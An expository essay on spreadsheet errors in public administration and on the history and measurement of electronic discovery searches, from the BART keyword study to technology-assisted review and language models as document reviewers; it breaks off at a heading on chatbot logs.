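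A spreadsheet with formulas is a program, but offices handled it as a document. Clerks wrote formulas without asking anyone's permission, and nobody registered or tested the results. Computing staff considered the spreadsheet the clerk's own business, and records staff treated it as one more item for the retention schedule. Agencies that printed spreadsheets for their records lost the formulas, as Judge Friedman pointed out in 1997.

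Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has collected research on spreadsheet errors for decades. His paper *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) cites a count of 65,806 spreadsheets on the departmental servers of two organisations, with an average of more than 4,000 formulas each. Nobody could check that many files thoroughly, so an organisation would have to know which ones mattered, and few kept a list of those.

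### How often spreadsheets are wrong

The evidence on spreadsheet error rates comes from experiments and audits. In the experiments, volunteers build a spreadsheet from a written problem, and researchers compare it with the correct solution. Across 14 such studies, 967 people working alone made mistakes in 3.9% of their cells on average. Professional programmers make mistakes at a similar rate, with between 1.9 and 3.7 errors per hundred lines in four large collections of industrial code inspections. Panko concludes that people make mistakes at roughly this rate in any work of similar difficulty, so the software is not to blame.

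A few wrong cells in a hundred matter because a spreadsheet's final figure usually depends on a long chain of other cells. *Correctness is not enough* (Pryor, 2008) gives the probability that at least one of n formulas is wrong as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that any one formula is wrong and mistakes are assumed to occur independently. At Panko's rate of 3.9%, a chain of 25 cells has a 63% chance of containing an error, and a chain of 100 cells a 98% chance. If the error rate were one-tenth as high, the 100-cell chain would still contain an error about a third of the time.

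Training helps less than managers tend to expect. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) describes an experiment that found no significant difference in error rates among undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience and business students with at least 250 hours of it. In one exercise, participants had to price two walls, each built by a crew of two working three eight-hour days. Over half of the errors were omissions rather than typing mistakes, and nearly all of the omissions came from leaving out the size of the crew, the number of days or the number of hours.

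In an audit, inspectors check a spreadsheet that an organisation actually uses. Panko lists 85 audits that took several days each, mostly by commercial firms, and 94% of them found errors. British taxpayers had submitted seven of the audited spreadsheets with their returns, and six of those were wrong.

Pryor objects to the 94% figure because auditors define a significant error differently, and because companies may choose to audit the spreadsheets they already distrust. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) gives a much lower figure, 24%, for seven sets of older audits covering 367 spreadsheets, and attributes it to methods that would have missed most errors.

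Not every spreadsheet error does harm. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) found that many mistakes in working files changed no result, although a few had large effects. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two heads of auditing practices told Panko that about 5% of spreadsheets had what one called "show stopper" errors. But the accounting firm KPMG, counting only errors that would matter to a decision-maker, found them in 91% of the 22 spreadsheets it audited. The evidence is strong that most large spreadsheets contain mistakes, but much weaker on how often those mistakes lead to bad decisions.

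People are also poor at finding errors. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found 60% of the errors on average. In one of these studies, experienced developers looked for 14 errors in a spreadsheet, and none found all 14. Fewer than one in ten noticed the three hardest. Software companies use teams of three or more for code inspections because an inspector working alone finds only 20% to 40% of the errors. An office that has a colleague look over an important spreadsheet is therefore likely to miss many of its errors. The office may never learn that the check missed so many, because people remember the errors they fixed and don't know how many they missed.

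### The West Coast rail franchise, 2012

In January 2012 Britain's Department for Transport invited bids to run trains on the West Coast main line, between London and Scotland, for more than thirteen years. The department feared that the winner might promise large payments and then walk away if revenue fell, so it planned to require risky bidders to have a subordinated loan facility. This was money the bidder's parent company committed in advance, which the train company could draw on in bad years.

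The department told bidders it would set the size of the loan by running a financial model through 500 possible economic futures and choosing a loan large enough for the company to default in no more than 22 of them (4.4%). The model went wrong in two ways, according to *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (Laidlaw, 2012). Sam Laidlaw was a businessman on the department's own board, so he was not a complete outsider, but he relied on the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine the model.

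Bidders submitted their figures in cash terms, which included future inflation. The model converted them to 2010 prices and gave its results in those prices. Officials read the results as cash, so the loans they considered were too small by nearly half.

Elasticity describes how strongly rail revenue responds to the economy. If national income is 5% lower than expected, revenue falls by about 7% with an elasticity of 1.4 and by about 9% with an elasticity of 1.8. The model used 1.4, from the latest edition of an industry handbook, but the guidance for bidders used 1.8, from an earlier edition. With 1.8 in the model, some bidders would have needed loans two to three times as large. Ernst & Young estimated that with the loans the department actually requested, companies could default in about 30% of the scenarios.

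Officials who had worked on the model remembered an internal review, but Laidlaw found no record of any audit. Outsiders could not check the model either. In March 2012 a department official told a Virgin manager that it was too basic to release and would be open to challenge, according to the manager's note of the conversation.

Besides the modelling errors, a committee of senior officials departed from the published method on 27 June 2012 by setting the loans partly on its own judgment. A possible adjustment discussed the day before would have raised the loan for FirstGroup, the leading bidder, and cut Virgin's to zero. The committee asked FirstGroup for £190 million and Virgin for £40 million, because it felt a contract of this size ought to have some loan behind it. The department's outside lawyers raised concerns within days. Nobody passed these concerns to the top of the department,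 and officials told the minister in writing that the loan had been calculated to keep the risk of default at 4.4%.

The department announced FirstGroup as the winner on 15 August. Virgin, which already ran the line, went to court. The department discovered the flaws while preparing its defence and cancelled the competition on 3 October. It also agreed to repay all four bidders' costs, an estimated £40 million, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

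Laidlaw blamed a rushed timetable, overstretched staff and committees with unclear powers. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also found unclear responsibilities and inadequate quality assurance. A better model would not have saved the award, because the committee was prepared to ignore its results. The department could not hand over its email data in time for a search, so Laidlaw worked mainly from interviews and documents that officials supplied.

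### England's missing Covid cases, 2020

Laboratories in England sent positive Covid test results to Public Health England (PHE), the national health protection agency. An automated process loaded the results into a central system, which supplied the daily case count and the contact tracers at NHS Test and Trace. Late on Friday 2 October 2020, PHE staff discovered that 15,841 cases from the previous eight days had never reached the central system. All the patients had received their results, but nobody had asked them about their close contacts, an estimated 48,000 people.

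Fetzer and Graeber (2020), in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, attribute the loss to XLS, an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. One test could fill several rows, so a file reached the limit with far fewer than 65,536 cases, and the process dropped the remaining cases.

Baroness Harding, who ran NHS Test and Trace, gave a different explanation ten days after the discovery. In a letter published by UK Parliament, she denied that an old format was the cause and wrote that some Excel files had not been uploaded because they exceeded a size threshold. The two accounts differ on whether the process cut off the end of a file or rejected the file, but in both, an Excel file grew past a fixed limit and nobody received a warning. The committee chairman had also asked how the system had been certified and which safety standards applied. Harding mentioned automated and manual checks,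 and a replacement already on order, but no certification. PHE's immediate fix was to split large files into smaller ones.

### What the lost cases cost

Two economists, Fetzer and Graeber, used the accident to measure whether contact tracing works. Researchers normally cannot tell, because areas with good tracing differ from others in many ways. Fetzer and Graeber argued that in this case it was random which areas lost the most cases.

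They compared archived versions of the government's case data to work out how many cases in each of 315 local areas had reached the tracers late. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in infections after the error in badly affected areas with the change in lightly affected ones. If infections in both groups had been following the same trend before the error, a later gap between them is probably due to the delayed cases.

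| Outcome | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra infections | 126,836 (22.5% of all cases in the period) | 185,188 (32.8%) |
| Extra deaths | 1,521 (30.6% of Covid deaths in the period) | 2,049 (41.2%) |

The lower figure amounts to about eight extra infections for every delayed case, which is possible because each infected contact could start a chain of others. Fetzer and Graeber advise against taking the sizes of their estimates at face value, since infections spread between areas and grow unevenly. The version published in a scientific journal in 2021 instead compared properly traced cases with the missed ones. The traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the next six weeks, according to the *Non-Technical Summary* on Thiemo Fetzer's website.

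Harding's letter casts some doubt on the design. She wrote that the missing cases were spread across the country in proportion to the current level of the virus. If so, the areas that lost the most cases already had the worst epidemics, and infections there might have risen faster anyway. Fetzer and Graeber tested for this and found no link between an area's losses and its earlier case levels or trends. Their results also held when they controlled for more than 50 local characteristics. Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, an appraisal of the study, accepts that they looked carefully for confounding factors but notes that some could have gone unmeasured.

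Harding also pointed out that three-quarters of the cases were at most a few days late. The health secretary told Parliament on the Monday that tracers had already reached 51% of the people concerned (Hancock, in *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*). Two weeks earlier, official advisers had judged that tracing was having a marginal effect on the epidemic. The evidence that the error caused deaths is good, but how many it caused is quite uncertain.

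### Data that did not show on the screen

In August 2023 the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request for the number of officers at each rank and staff at each grade. An employee downloaded the personnel data into an Excel file, added worksheets for the counts and later deleted the worksheets not needed for the reply. The employee missed the original worksheet of personnel data because it was hidden. A reviewer also missed it, and the police posted the file on a public website.

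The hidden worksheet listed the surnames, initials, ranks, workplaces and departments of 9,483 people, the entire workforce. It was online for more than two hours before officers noticed and reported it. Dissident republicans still try to kill police officers in Northern Ireland, and some officers conceal their job even from relatives. The chief constable later said that dissidents had obtained the list.

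The Ministry of Defence had made a similar mistake in February 2022, with worse consequences. An official checking applications from Afghans seeking refuge in Britain emailed a spreadsheet that he believed covered about 150 people, but it held data on some 18,700 applicants, many of whom feared the Taliban because they had worked with British forces. The ministry learned of the leak only in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook. The government obtained a court order that kept the leak secret until July 2025, and meanwhile brought thousands of Afghans to Britain under an undisclosed scheme.

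In the White House email case, a printout was dangerous because it left out names that the computer held. Here a printout would have been safer than the file because it would have left out data that the file held. An official who checks a document only on the screen cannot be sure what else the file contains.

The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, fined the police £750,000 and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without its policy of reducing fines for public bodies. It took no action against the ministry. In September 2023 it also told public authorities to stop publishing original spreadsheets in response to information requests and to convert them to simpler formats such as CSV. A CSV file contains one plain table and cannot hold a hidden worksheet, so this rule would have prevented the police leak without requiring anybody to be more careful.

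### Britain gives each model an owner

After the rail franchise collapsed, the government asked Sir Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, to review how departments checked their models. In his March 2013 report, he counted more than 500 models that were critical to government business. He recommended that each model have one senior responsible owner who would make sure somebody had checked it, and that departments report every year on how they did this.

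The UK government's *The Aqua Book* (2015) turned the review into guidance. The current edition, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), came out in July 2025 and divides responsibility among four roles:

- The commissioner asks for the analysis and accepts it as fit for purpose.
- The analyst designs the work, carries it out and tests it.
- The assurer reviews the analyst's tests, runs more if necessary and reports errors.
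- The approver scrutinises the work of both and confirms that the checking was adequate.

One person may take several roles in a small job, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people. A named individual is accountable for each role, even when a team fills it. The department's accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending, is accountable for having a proper checking process. Analysts should also keep logs of assumptions and decisions, showing who made each one and who approved it.

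If the rail model had gone through this process, an assurer who compared the assumptions log with the guidance for bidders would probably have noticed the two elasticities, and tracing one loan figure by hand would have exposed the confusion over prices. The process would also have left a record of the review. But the committee could still have set the loans by its own judgment and misinformed the minister, because no check on a model stops officials from disregarding the model.

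The AQuA Book covers analysis for use in decisions, and defines a model as a tool for studying or understanding part of the real world. Many troublesome spreadsheets are neither:

| Failure | What the file did | Would the AQuA Book's checks apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Rail franchise | Estimated the risk of default | Yes |
| Covid cases | Carried test results between systems | Probably not |
| Northern Ireland police | Answered an information request | Probably not |
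| Afghan applicants | Listed people for checking | No |

### American rules for accounts and banks

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. An outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls at most larger companies. A spreadsheet that feeds figures into the accounts falls under these controls, but one that an engineer uses to plan maintenance does not. In 2004 the White House budget office introduced a similar yearly assessment for large federal agencies, but did not generally require an outside auditor's opinion.

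The most detailed American rules on models apply to banks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator issued guidance that called for banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers validate them. Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

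The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas, including inventories, clear responsibilities, and challenge by experts with enough independence and standing to force changes. But it is looser in three ways. Regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. And it defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory, which excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because regulators consider them too new and fast-changing.

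Exempting simple arithmetic from validation is sensible because a bank that had to validate every expenses sheet would have little time for its credit models. But most of the mistakes in Panko's experiments were in ordinary spreadsheets, and the theory behind a calculation has little effect on whether somebody adds up the wrong column.

### Whether errors fell

No study seems to have compared spreadsheet error rates before and after Sarbanes-Oxley, the Macpherson review or the bank guidance. These rules could well have helped, since independent inspection does find errors. But Panko argues that organisations should reject any method of reducing errors until somebody has rigorously shown that it works, and nobody has shown that for these rules.

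Individual cases show that errors still get through. JPMorgan was subject to the 2011 guidance when it adopted a new model in early 2012 to measure the risk of a large trading portfolio. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have used their average, which made the portfolio look much safer than it was. The bank's reviewers had approved the model. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, mainly because of the traders' decisions, though the faulty figures helped hide the danger.

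In October 2023 the Department for Education admitted that an error in its pupil forecasts had led it to tell schools in England to expect about £370 million more for 2024-25 than the budget allowed. The department's checking process had missed the mistake. It then investigated why, and published an outside review that praised the staff for taking responsibility. In 2012 the transport department could not produce any record of its model's review, so accountability has probably improved more than accuracy.

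Better evidence on whether these checks work would not be hard to gather. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, has a small team that independently reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its critical models. The team could count the errors it finds each year and publish the totals.

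## Electronic discovery, 1985 to 2026

In the discovery stage of an American civil case, each party must hand over the relevant documents it holds if its opponent asks for them. Electronic discovery, or e-discovery, is the same duty applied to email, databases and other computer files. Agencies face it when somebody sues them, and they do much the same kind of search to answer freedom of information requests. People outside a department rarely ask how its staff checked a spreadsheet, but in a lawsuit the other side pays lawyers to find out what an office missed.

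### From the first warning to the handover

Suppose a transport agency dismisses an engineer in March. In April her lawyer writes to complain that her managers were punishing her for reporting a fault. The agency would then go through six steps.

1. The duty to preserve starts as soon as the agency can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Here that is April, even if the engineer does not sue until the autumn.
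2. The agency's lawyers issue a legal hold. They tell her managers and colleagues to keep anything about her or the fault, and they tell the technology staff to stop automatic deletion in those people's accounts.
3. Staff collect copies of the relevant people's email, files and phone messages, without changing dates or other hidden details.
4. The lawyers search the collection for documents that may be relevant, traditionally with a list of words.
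5. Reviewers read what the search returned. They decide whether each document answers the request and whether it is privileged, meaning that the agency may withhold it, as it may with confidential legal advice.
6. The agency produces the remaining documents, and a lawyer signs the response.

A failure at the second step destroys evidence. If the fourth step fails, the evidence survives, but the engineer will probably never learn of the failure because she cannot see what the agency holds. Courts have never demanded a perfect search, only a reasonable effort in good faith, according to *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010).

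### Recall and precision

Suppose the agency collects 100,000 emails, and 1,000 of them are relevant. The search returns 800 emails, of which 600 are relevant. Its recall is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%, and its precision is 600 out of 800, or 75%. Reviewers notice poor precision at once because they have to read the irrelevant emails, but they do not notice poor recall because the 400 relevant emails that the search missed are mixed in with 98,800 irrelevant ones.

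In a real case nobody knows the total number of relevant emails, but the lawyers can estimate it by reading a random sample of what the search left behind. If they read 2,400 of the remaining 99,200 emails and find 10 relevant ones, they can expect about 413 in the whole remainder, which puts recall at 59%. Because 10 is a small number, a different sample might easily have contained 5 or 18, so the result is consistent with any recall from about 44% to 75%.

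### A search that found a fifth of the evidence

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested IBM's STAIRS search system on the files for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The files contained just under 40,000 documents, or roughly 350,000 pages. Users could search for any word or combination of words.

The two main defence lawyers made 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches and sent the lawyers copies of what they found. The lawyers could ask for more searches as often as they liked, and stopped only when they stated in writing that they were satisfied, meaning they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

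To find what the searches had missed, the researchers then sampled parts of the collection that seemed likely to hold more relevant documents. They gave the samples to the lawyers, who did not know that these were different from their own search results. For the 40 requests they measured, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The recall figure is an upper limit because they sampled only the promising parts of the collection.

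The searches failed because nobody could guess all the words people had used. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everybody knew why they were there. One device was "trap correction" in the search, but the researchers found documents that called it the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They gave up after a full week, with no reason to think they had found every name for it.

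Searchers also lost documents by narrowing their searches. A single common word could return more than 10,000 documents, so they required several words at once. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of a given word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. If these chances are independent, each required word multiplies recall by 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A search that requires five words then finds 0.49⁵, or less than 3%, of the relevant documents.

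*STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) identifies the lawsuit as one over the construction of BART, the Bay Area's rapid transit system, with $237 million at stake. The case had settled by the time of the study, partly because the defence had convinced the other side that it had better control of the documents.

The lawyers did somewhat better on the documents they rated "vital". Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, reports recall of about 48% for these, though the lawyers had said they needed all of them. He also says the system held only selected passages from the documents, about 100,000 pages of text. Some searches may therefore have failed because a word was in a passage that nobody had entered.

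### Was 20% a bad result?

Gerard Salton, a leading researcher on automatic searching, thought the BART lawyers' result was a good one. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986), he complained that Blair and Maron had recommended human indexing over full-text searching without comparing the two. He compared their result with results from Medlars, a medical literature service whose human experts indexed every article. When Medlars users searched narrowly, they got 80% precision and 19% recall, almost the same as the BART lawyers got. In a test on 44,000 aerospace documents, searching the words of titles and abstracts found 78% of the relevant items, while searching human-assigned index terms found 56%.

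Blair responded by questioning how the other studies had measured recall. He cited the information scientist Don Swanson, who had argued that the Medlars evaluation and other classic tests used biased methods. In 1996 Blair added that a careless evaluator finds few of the documents that a search missed and so reports high recall, while a persistent one finds more of them and reports lower recall.

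Salton was right that the experiment gave no support for going back to human indexers. That matters less to a court than the gap between the 75% of the evidence the lawyers believed they had found and the 20% they had actually found. Lawyers who know that a search has found only a fifth of the evidence can search again, but these lawyers didn't know and signed off on the results.

Blair and Maron also considered the objection that the searchers were to blame, since some combination of words would have retrieved nearly every relevant document. They compared this objection to a locksmith selling a combination lock and telling the customer to work out the combination. When the lawyers ran their own searches on five of the requests, their average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

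### Thirty-two million White House emails

The Justice Department faced the problem on a much larger scale after it sued the tobacco companies for racketeering in 1999. The case opened 32 million White House emails to discovery, a collection that existed in searchable form largely because of the Armstrong lawsuit. The government searched 18 million of them with carefully built keyword combinations and got 200,000 possible matches. Twenty-five people spent six months reading these one by one for relevance and privilege.

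Baron, then a lawyer at the National Archives, concluded that his agency could not repeat the exercise on a collection ten times the size. At the tobacco team's pace, reading even 1% of 320 million emails would take eight years. He also found little research on which search methods worked best for lawyers, and helped start some.

The result was the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme in which research teams test search methods on the same documents. From 2006, organisers made up lawsuits and document requests, and teams searched about 7 million real tobacco company records for documents that matched the requests.

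For each request, two lawyers negotiated a set of search terms, as opposing sides might. One request asked for scientific studies of the health effects of indoor air quality. The defence lawyer proposed "health effect" within ten words of "air quality", the plaintiff's lawyer wanted almost any research document that mentioned health, and they settled in between. In 2007 these negotiated searches found on average 22% of the relevant documents, and 29% of the documents they returned were relevant. The method was more careful than what most lawyers used, but the share of relevant documents it found was close to what Blair and Maron had measured two decades earlier.

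In 2007, when each experimental system returned as many documents as the lawyers' negotiated search, none found more relevant documents on average. In 2008, when the requests were broader, seven of ten teams found more than the negotiated search did.

A second exercise gave each team up to ten hours with a lawyer who decided what counted as relevant. In 2008, one team out of four found 62% of the documents on in-store cigarette marketing, and the other three found less than 20%. The successful team had used far more of the lawyer's time than the others. Oard and colleagues warn that four teams are too few to prove a connection, but the pattern fits the BART case, where the searchers struggled mainly because they didn't know how people had talked about the subject.

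The human judges in these tests were unreliable too. Volunteers with legal training marked 13,500 documents in 2008. Teams appealed 966 of the markings, and the lawyer in charge overturned 79% of those. In a separate check, a second volunteer agreed with the first on only 58% of the documents the first had marked relevant.

### Software against reviewers

Until then, most lawyers had assumed that having people read every document was the best method, if the client could afford it. Grossman and Cormack (2011) tested that assumption with the 2009 TREC results in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*.

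In a typical technology-assisted review, an experienced lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant. A model learns which features go with each mark and ranks the rest of the collection by likely relevance. The lawyer marks some of the top-ranked documents, the model learns from these, and the cycle continues until few new relevant documents turn up.

In 2009 eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Grossman and Cormack took five results from two of the best teams, one from the University of Waterloo in Canada and the other from H5, a commercial firm that relied more on search rules written by experts. They compared these with manual review by volunteers and professional reviewers, using those reviewers' first markings of a sample of the emails to estimate how well they would have done on the whole collection. They scored both the teams' results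 and the manual review against the final markings, after appeals.

| Subject of the request | Assisted recall | Assisted precision | Manual recall | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 91% | 76% | 5% |
| Deals under one accounting standard | 67% | 88% | 80% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 69% | 25% | 13% |
| Keeping or destroying documents | 76% | 84% | 37% | 26% |
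| Football and gambling on it | 76% | 91% | 79% | 89% |
| Average | 77% | 85% | 59% | 32% |

The assisted teams read about 2% of the emails on average. Manual review did as well as they did on football, which is easy to recognise, and found more of the emails about accounting deals. The difference in average recall could be due to chance, but the difference in precision could not. The manual reviewers did worse on precision because they marked thousands of irrelevant emails as relevant.

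According to JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, Grossman and Cormack attributed most of the documents the reviewers missed to plain mistakes or misreadings of the request, and only 4% to reasonable disagreement between lawyers. The cause matters because a disagreement about relevance would not be evidence that the software was better.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Cormack led the Waterloo team, which produced four of the five results. Picking strong teams shows what the method can do when used skillfully, but only 5 of the 24 results submitted that year reached 70% recall. Teams also had reason to appeal only the markings that hurt them, so an error shared by a team and the reviewers would have stayed in the final answers.

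Robert Keeling and other lawyers also objected, in the 2020 paper *Humans Against the Machines*, that people had helped the winning teams, so the results could not show that software alone beats human review, or that lawyers should stop checking its output. Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that when people screen documents after the software has finished, precision rises but recall falls, because reviewers throw out relevant documents along with the irrelevant ones. They also reported a material error in Keeling's results. Keeling's narrower point about software alone still holds, because the 2011 comparison tested people working with software against people working alone.

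Later evidence supports relying more on the software. In a 2016 TREC test with a simulated reviewer, a fully automatic method scored 0.71 on a measure that balances recall and precision, while two methods that let people help choose the documents scored 0.67 and 0.51 (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017, *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*).

### Why lawyers began to care

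Lawyers paid more attention to missing evidence once judges started to punish parties for it. Laura Zubulake, who sold stocks at UBS, sued the bank for sex discrimination in 2002. UBS employees deleted emails after the bank's lawyers had told them to keep everything, and some backup tapes disappeared.

UBS argued that restoring the surviving tapes would cost too much. Judge Shira Scheindlin had it restore five that Zubulake chose, and these contained about 600 relevant emails. Based on this sample, she ordered UBS to restore the rest and pay three-quarters of the cost.

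In later rulings, she held that an organisation must suspend routine destruction of records and issue a legal hold as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and that its lawyers must check whether people obey the hold. She let the jury assume that the lost emails would have hurt UBS's case. In 2005 the jury awarded Zubulake $29.3 million.

In the tobacco case, a judge had ordered Philip Morris to preserve documents, and the company's own policy required staff to print and keep relevant email. At least eleven senior employees did not, while the company's system went on deleting old messages. In 2004 the judge fined the company $2.75 million. The National Archives was still letting agencies print and file their email, and no agency faced a comparable fine.

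From December 2006, the federal rules of civil procedure expressly covered "electronically stored information" and made the parties discuss it early in a case. They also gave some protection to organisations that lost data through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system. That protection did not help Washington's transit authority, which left automatic deletion on for about two years after it was sued over its services for disabled passengers. In 2007 a judge ordered it to restore backup tapes.

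Courts have been less severe about a missing hold. The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey never issued one after employees complained of discrimination in promotions, and it destroyed at least 32 promotion files. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected Scheindlin's view, from another case, that failing to issue a hold is gross negligence in itself. The 2015 version of Rule 37(e), with its test of intent, was more lenient still. Large companies had complained that fear of sanctions made them keep everything.

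By then the fear had changed how lawyers worked. Organisations that kept more documents had more to search, and the tobacco case had shown what it cost to read even a small fraction of a large collection.

### Accidental disclosure

Lawyers also read every document by hand to avoid giving the other side a privileged one by mistake. After such a mistake, a court might decide that the client had given up the right to keep that document secret, and sometimes other documents on the same subject as well.

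In a 2008 case in Maryland, a company used seventy keywords to pick out its privileged documents and handed over 165 of them by accident. Judge Paul Grimm held that it had lost the privilege over them because its lawyers could not explain how they had chosen the words and had not sampled the remaining documents to see whether the search had worked.

Congress reduced this risk in September 2008 with Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A party that discloses a privileged document by accident now keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the mistake and acted promptly to correct it. A judge may also order that disclosures in a case will not waive the privilege, and the order binds other courts. Lawyers could therefore let software do more of the sorting, with less risk that a mistake would waive the client's privilege.

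### How a judge can accept a method without reading it

A judge can read a list of search words and form an opinion of it, but that opinion may not be a good one. In 2008 prosecutors had to search State Department records for evidence about a consular official accused of speeding up visas in return for gifts. They used words such as "early" and "expedite", which also returned emails about dentist appointments. The defence said the words were inadequate. Judge John Facciola replied that anyone would be going "where angels fear to tread" by judging search terms without expert evidence.

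A trained model is harder still to judge by inspection. It may weigh tens of thousands of words and phrases, and no single one of them decides whether a document is relevant. In February 2012 Judge Andrew Peck became the first judge to approve the method in a published opinion, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails. The employer's lawyers would take these steps:

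- They would read a random sample of 2,399 emails to estimate how many in the collection were relevant.
- They would train the software over about seven rounds, marking at least 500 documents in each.
- They would show the plaintiffs the documents they used for training, including irrelevant ones, unless they were privileged.
- At the end they would read another 2,399 emails from those the software had rejected, to see whether it had missed anything important.

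Peck did not need to understand the model's weights, because the final sample would test the result. *Selected Court Citations*, by Grossman and Cormack, reproduces a passage in which he wrote that the goal is higher recall and precision than another method would give, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. He cited their 2011 article. He also refused to let the employer decide in advance to hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, since nobody yet knew how many relevant ones would rank lower.

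The plaintiffs had accepted the software in principle but objected that this protocol was unreliable. They had a point about the sample. It can estimate the relevant share of the whole collection to within two percentage points, but if only 1% of the emails are relevant, the estimate of recall depends on the few relevant ones that happen to turn up in the samples, as in the example of the engineer.

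Reviewers' mistakes make it even harder to measure how well a search works when few documents are relevant. If a reviewer wrongly marked one in 500 irrelevant documents as relevant, then across 7 million documents the search would appear to have missed 14,000 relevant ones, even if it had missed none. Oard and colleagues encountered this problem in 2009 on a request with very few relevant documents, where all the automated systems appeared to have failed.

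Sampling also cannot detect documents that nobody collected, such as messages on a manager's own phone. But the traditional alternative was a lawyer's assurance that staff had read everything carefully, and the TREC results showed that such assurances were unreliable. In 2015 Peck wrote that courts would routinely allow a party to use technology-assisted review if it wanted to.

Courts would not force a party to use technology-assisted review. In 2016 a woman suing New York City for discrimination asked Judge Andrew Peck to make the city use it instead of keywords. He agreed that it was generally better and cheaper, but held that the city could choose its own method as long as the search was reasonable. A public body could therefore keep using keywords, and its opponent had to show that the search had missed something.

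### Freedom of information searches

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives anyone the right to request federal records. An agency sued over a request normally defends its search with a sworn statement of where and how its staff looked. The court asks whether the search was reasonable and seldom lets the requester test the search.

In *National Day Laborer Organizing Network v. ICE* (2012), heard by Scheindlin, the judge in the Zubulake case, immigrants' groups had asked several agencies for records of whether local governments could opt out of a programme that sent arrested people's fingerprints to immigration officials. Some agencies had let employees search their own files and could not say which search terms they had used. Scheindlin held that such searches were inadequate unless the agencies could show how they had done them. She thought agencies should not simply trust employees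 to design good searches, because that is not part of most employees' jobs. She told the agencies to work with the requesters on better searches and recommended machine learning as an alternative to keywords.

Twelve years later, most agencies were not using machine learning for this work. In a survey for 2024 by the Office of Government Information Services, the federal ombudsman for the Freedom of Information Act, 50 of the 269 agencies and offices subject to the act (18.6%) said they used AI or machine learning to organise records for these searches. Another 209 said they did not, and 10 did not know (*Assessing Freedom of Information Act Compliance*, 2025).

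A much larger share, 73.6%, said they used e-discovery tools, about the same as in 2020. But the question covered tools for either freedom of information requests or lawsuits, so some agencies may use them only for lawsuits. One agency said its lawyers had e-discovery software and its information staff used a different tool. Of the 58 agencies that explained why they had no such tools, 48% said the tools were not available and 40% mentioned cost. Some were too small to benefit from them, including one with fewer than 15 staff that kept everything on a single server.

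Nearly half of the agencies had found records that they should have destroyed under their retention schedules. Once somebody requests such a record, the agency has to process it and keep it until any appeal is over. Neglecting the schedules therefore gives searchers more to read, whatever software they use.

Agencies also have fewer people for the work. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that full-time staff handling FOIA requests at 25 large departments and agencies fell by 16% in a year, while backlogs there grew by 27%. FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security ended the year with 245,572 pending requests and planned to add more automation.

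In *FOIA's Future*, Baron and Wilczek (2026) speculate that AI agents with chatbots will transform how people request records over the coming decades. Staff shortages make the idea attractive, but requesters usually cannot demand samples like those the plaintiffs got in *Da Silva Moore*. If an agent searches badly, the requester may see only a short letter reporting that the agency found nothing.

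### Language models as reviewers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let a lawyer describe in ordinary words what is relevant instead of marking thousands of examples. The model then reads each document, decides whether it is relevant and gives a reason. It can recognise that an "unfortunate situation" is an accident, a connection the searchers in the BART case missed.

A badly worded description can cause the same mistake across the whole collection, though, whereas a tired reviewer's mistakes are more scattered. The model may also give a convincing reason for a wrong decision. The test that Peck approved still works, because lawyers can read random samples of the kept and rejected documents and estimate recall without knowing how the model decided.

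### Chatbot logs and privilege

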